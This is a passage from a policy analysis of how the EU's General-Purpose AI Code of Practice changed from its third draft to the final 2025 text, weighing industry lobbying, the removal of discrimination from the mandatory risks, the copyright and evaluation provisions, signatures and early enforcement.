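The industry did well, but it lost on external assessment, one of the more intrusive safety measures. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, the third draft required independent assessments throughout a model's life, starting before its release. A later industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed several improvements but still found provisions that were "overly complex,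 inflexible, beyond AI Act requirements". These papers can't show how often Google or Microsoft succeeded, but they do show that the chairs did not simply accept whatever the industry wanted.

In some cases the chairs also had their own reasons. They wrote that they had dropped several performance indicators because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet the target without serving its purpose. This is a good argument, even if it is close to the industry's complaint about perverse incentives.

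### The legal argument and the protests

The chairs also explained the change on discrimination, writing in the third draft that they had "sharpened" the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said the risks they removed were serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or other laws, including those on data protection and online platforms.

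The Act's definition of systemic risk partly supports this, because it contains the same condition. The second draft attributed discrimination to "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its abilities, which fits that definition poorly. In a box in the same draft, the AI Office wrote that its own guidelines might be a better place for the list of risks, since the definition had to apply uniformly to all providers, including those that did not sign the code. It wrote this before the companies could have responded to the draft. The AI Office didn't say that discrimination should be removed from the list, but its note shows that legal doubts about the list did not come only from industry.

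CDT disputed the chairs' reasoning a week after the third draft appeared. It pointed out that the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. The recitals also describe systemic risk as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and a biased model can pass its bias on to many products. CDT argued that even on the narrow reading, some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it.

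CDT also argued that the other laws leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections of fundamental rights apply to AI systems, and a product built on a powerful model may fall outside the high-risk categories. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The narrow reading is defensible because the definition is in an article of the Act, and articles carry more weight than recitals. CDT is more convincing about other laws. Independent experts could have reached the chairs' conclusion without any lobbying, but the companies were telling officials that the draft exceeded the Act. Their papers may have persuaded people, which would still be influence, though less troubling than a concession made under pressure.

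Others protested to Commissioner Virkkunen. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the loophole, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Civil society organisations objected in an open letter that measures against fundamental rights abuses, child sexual abuse material and privacy violations had become voluntary, and that the burden of assessment would fall on firms building products on the models. The signatories of a joint letter published by CDT (2025) warned that the draft was unfit as a basis for future standards and departed from the international scientific report on AI safety. Part of this criticism also applied to the second draft, which had already put privacy and child sexual abuse material on its secondary list. Discrimination was the risk that lost its mandatory status in March.

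### Political pressure and the threat not to sign

The politics around the Code changed between the two drafts. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. That month the Trump administration also threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined large American technology companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told the groups that there was "a lot of pressure" from Washington not to enforce regulation.

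The most direct American intervention came six weeks after the third draft, so it could only have affected the final text. In late April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, Euronews (2025) reported. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission wrote that the Code was excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

The Commission was also moving towards deregulation. It had dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and in Paris Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs were formally independent but needed the Commission's approval, so her promise may have led them to soften the text even if they never saw a lobby paper. This explanation partly overlaps with lobbying, because Virkkunen spoke a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, and the companies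 had been arguing their case in terms of competitiveness.

Political pressure of this kind explains a general softening better than it explains individual changes. The legal argument and the specific request from Google and Microsoft each explain why discrimination was dropped from the mandatory list while manipulation stayed, but political pressure does not.

The threat not to sign probably gave every request from the large companies more weight. Torchio and Goodger date press coverage of Meta's opposition to 5 February 2025, three weeks after written comments on the second draft had closed and five weeks before the third appeared. Because the threat was public, the chairs didn't need a private warning to know about it. One anonymous civil society representative thought the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, but would give them "enough to get them to sign". The third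 draft would fit that account, since it narrowed the dataset checks and demoted discrimination but made external assessment stricter. The chairs might, however, have made the same choices on the merits.

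## The final Code of July 2025 and the reactions to it

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after "Coded for Privileged Access". The chairs strengthened several copyright commitments but deleted what remained of the check on third-party datasets. Discrimination stayed off the list of mandatory risks, although companies must now look harder for risks beyond that list.

### From the third draft to the final text

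The table compares the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* with the final wording in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website where one of the vice-chairs posted the full text. The last two rows go slightly beyond the two groups' main examples.

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory of the safety chapter must assess | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | The same four, now called "specified systemic risks" | Same |
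| Discrimination and other fundamental rights risks | "Other types of risks for potential consideration" | Examples that companies "will draw upon when compiling the list" | Somewhat stronger |
| Third-party datasets | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about how crawlers collected the material | No commitment | Weaker |
| Pirated sources | "reasonable efforts to exclude" piracy domains from web crawling | "exclude from their web-crawling" sites that authorities recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" | Stronger |
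| Infringing outputs | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" of memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent" infringing copies of training content | Stronger |
| Complaints by rights holders | A complaints mechanism, but companies "may refuse to act" on unfounded or excessive complaints | Companies must act "in a diligent, non-arbitrary manner and within a reasonable time", with narrower exceptions | Stronger |
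| Outside evaluation before release | "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" | "model evaluations" | Somewhat weaker |
| Publication of safety documents | Full documents or summaries, "where necessary" for assessing and mitigating risks | "a summarised version", "if and insofar as necessary" | Somewhat weaker |

### Discrimination and other risks

For risks outside the mandatory four, the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, replaces the third draft's test of foreseeability with a procedure. The company first lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It must base the list on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and take account of serious incidents, what it learns from monitoring its models after release, and relevant information from the AI Office.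 It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

This makes it harder for a company to ignore discrimination at the start. But it could still exclude the risk at the last step, because the condition about high-impact capabilities remains.

The result is stricter than the third draft but weaker than the second. Google and Microsoft still got most of what they wanted, because a company must now consider discrimination but can conclude that it does not count.

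Some smaller changes went the other way. The chairs added a model's reach, which CDT had called relevant in March, to the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. They also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of possible sources of risk. Neither addition removes the capability condition, but the AI Office can cite either if a company leaves discrimination out.

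### Copyright

The groups' fears came true most clearly with the dataset check. The second draft required due diligence on datasets that a company obtained from others, and the third draft reduced this to asking whether the crawlers had followed robots.txt. The final Code has no such commitment and only notes that copyright law still applies to material that third parties crawled and signatories used. In *EU Publishes Final Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm William Fry calls this "a practical blind spot", because companies can buy or license datasets without asking detailed questions about their origin.

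The gap also limits the stronger rule on piracy. A signatory must keep its own crawlers, and any that others run on its behalf, away from recognised piracy sites. "Reasonable efforts" are no longer enough, and sites with substantial legitimate uses are no longer exempt. But the rule covers only crawling, and the Code contains no specific commitment against acquiring a ready-made collection of pirated books, as Meta did with LibGen. Writers can still sue under copyright law, but they first have to find out that the company used their books.

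The commitments on outputs improved more clearly. The third draft addressed models that "repeatedly" produced infringing material, whereas the final Code requires safeguards against infringing copies of training content in general. William Fry describes this as a move from mitigating a risk to preventing it. The third draft exempted providers of open-source models from banning infringing uses, but the final Code requires them to warn users that such uses are prohibited.

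Companies also have to follow certain machine-readable opt-outs besides robots.txt, whereas the third draft required only "best efforts" to do so. The chairs narrowed this commitment slightly by requiring that some of these protocols be "technically implementable".

The final Code does more to address models that reproduce an author's book and gives the author a better way to complain, but it does less about how the book got into the training data, which was the European Writers' Council's main worry. Organisations of authors, publishers and performers were still dissatisfied.

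### Outside evaluation and publication

The chairs kept most of the mandatory outside assessment that industry had opposed since the second draft. Before releasing a model, a signatory must have independent evaluators test it, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that qualifies as a safe reference, or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. If it can't find any, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The third draft had much the same exceptions.

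However, the third draft would have had outside evaluators assess the systemic risks, partly by testing the model. The final text requires them to conduct only the model evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The company can judge for itself what the results mean for the overall risk.

The Code's publication requirement became weaker in two steps. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The third required this only where necessary, a change the chairs said would align the Code better with the AI Act. The final Code keeps that condition and requires only summaries. Outsiders need both documents to check a company's safety claims, because the frameworks describe how the company manages risk in general and the model reports describe how it has done so for a particular model.

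This change drew protests before publication. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) reports that on 7 July a group of civil society organisations and academics asked for more public transparency, especially about risk management, and argued that the AI Act allowed it. Bertuzzi's *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (2025) reports that two days later members of the European Parliament from several parties objected to "the last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and to weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation.

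"Removal" is too strong a word if the parliamentarians were comparing the final Code with the third draft, because the final Code kept a limited duty to publish. They may have been comparing it with a later version that was never public. Their other point has some support. For example, the third draft required evaluations reported to the AI Office to meet the standard of a paper accepted at a major machine learning conference or by a leading journal. The final appendix on evaluations still requires rigour and reproducibility but omits that benchmark.

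Protection for whistleblowers also lost prominence. The third draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. In the final Code, non-retaliation is one item in an "and/or" list under the heading of a healthy risk culture. But companies must now keep information on serious incidents for at least five years, up from three.

### Who was satisfied

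In *AI Act* (2025), a statement issued the day the Code was published, the trade association CCIA Europe said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It singled out external evaluations as overly prescriptive and said that key measures still went beyond the AI Act. It also thought signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign.

CCIA Europe was harshest about copyright, where it said the text had "worsened" through new measures on complaints, search engines and opt-outs. The third draft already covered all three. The duties on complaints and opt-outs did become firmer, so part of the objection is fair. But the passage on search engines only encourages companies to act, and it became narrower. The final version refers to direct harm to a site's indexing, while the third draft referred to any negative effect on how easily people could find the content.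 CCIA Europe's statement also does not mention the deletion of the dataset check, which was a clear gain for the industry. A lobby group has good reason to keep complaining after a partial success, so its complaints are weak evidence that the Code was strict.

Civil society groups were divided. WITNESS, which had criticised the third draft, found the final Code "more balanced" than the earlier drafts. It welcomed the broader approach to systemic risk, the monitoring of models after release and the complaints channel for rights holders. But it was still concerned that the drafters had put the private sector's interests ahead of requests for stronger fundamental rights protections, and it wanted a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation.

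The praise for the Code's treatment of systemic risk fits the changes in the text. But WITNESS overstated the transparency requirements when it wrote that companies must produce "publicly accessible documentation" of their models. The final transparency chapter only encourages them to consider making the documentation public. Article 19 was much harsher and on 29 July called the Code a "masterclass in corporate compromise".

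Brando Benifei, an MEP who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, Andrews reports. He added: "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code." He and his colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the text as a compromise and a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, although both had joined the protest about late changes. Benifei did not say which concessions he meant or how the companies had obtained them. Still, he was defending the Code, so his remark about them carries more weight than a campaigner's would.

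Commissioner Virkkunen, trying to win signatures, recommended the Code to model providers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". A critic could read this as an admission of industry influence, though not necessarily a correct one, since "stakeholders" also covered civil society and rights holders.

The nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter defended it in a joint statement, which Zacherl also put online. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" and said writing it had involved difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but did not discuss lobbying.

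One of their requests, relevant to the dispute about discrimination, was for the Commission to state clearly that the duties on systemic risk apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and they feared that hundreds of models would soon exceed the AI Act's computing threshold. They had used the same narrow reading in March to explain the removal of discrimination. They repeated it in their own names after the drafting was over, which makes it more likely that they believed it and were not just looking for an excuse to accommodate Google and Microsoft. The companies may still have helped to persuade them.

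### Signatures and refusals

By 1 August 2025, some 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta had already said it would not sign. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, that had signed the whole Code. The reason for the lower number is unclear. The Commission's list did not include Apple, which had been on the invitation list for the provider workshops, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

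Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI must therefore show another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter is by far the longest and probably the most expensive to follow, so xAI's choice suggests that cost was not its only concern.

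Meta's refusal to sign counts against the idea that the chairs wrote the Code to suit the largest companies. Meta had demanded significant changes and evidently didn't get enough of them. The chairs, or the Commission, were prepared to lose one of the most important providers. But the refusal also shows that the threat not to sign had been serious, which makes it more plausible that the drafters took such threats into account earlier.

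The other signatures are harder to interpret. Most of the leading American developers signed. The drafters may have conceded just enough to win them over, but the developers might also have signed a stricter text, because refusing would not have freed them from the AI Act. Google and Microsoft's signatures therefore show that they preferred the final Code to devising their own way to comply, but not how much stricter the chairs could have made it before either company refused to sign.

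### The Code in force

On 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55", in an opinion quoted by the compliance firm Dastra. This made the Code an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. But a text can be adequate in law and still be weaker than an earlier draft, so the finding does not resolve the two groups' complaint. The Commission also had an interest in the outcome, because its own AI Office had organised the drafting.

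Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies have signed the Code, which has not spared them scrutiny, but these questions are not findings that anyone broke the rules.

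Staffing may limit the AI Office's ability to enforce the code. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its enforcement powers took effect. A year earlier, the safety chairs had said that the AI Office's safety unit needed 100. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small staff matters more under a code with many flexible terms, because officials have to argue case by case about whether a safeguard was "appropriate" or a publication "necessary".

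The European Ombudsman closed her separate inquiry into energy data in October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for data on energy consumption.

The European Commission has begun to publish guidance on how to read the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) was published on 28 October, fifteen months after the final text. It gives companies a detailed checklist for the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Some participants had found this commitment too prescriptive in the second draft, and the chairs made it more flexible in response.
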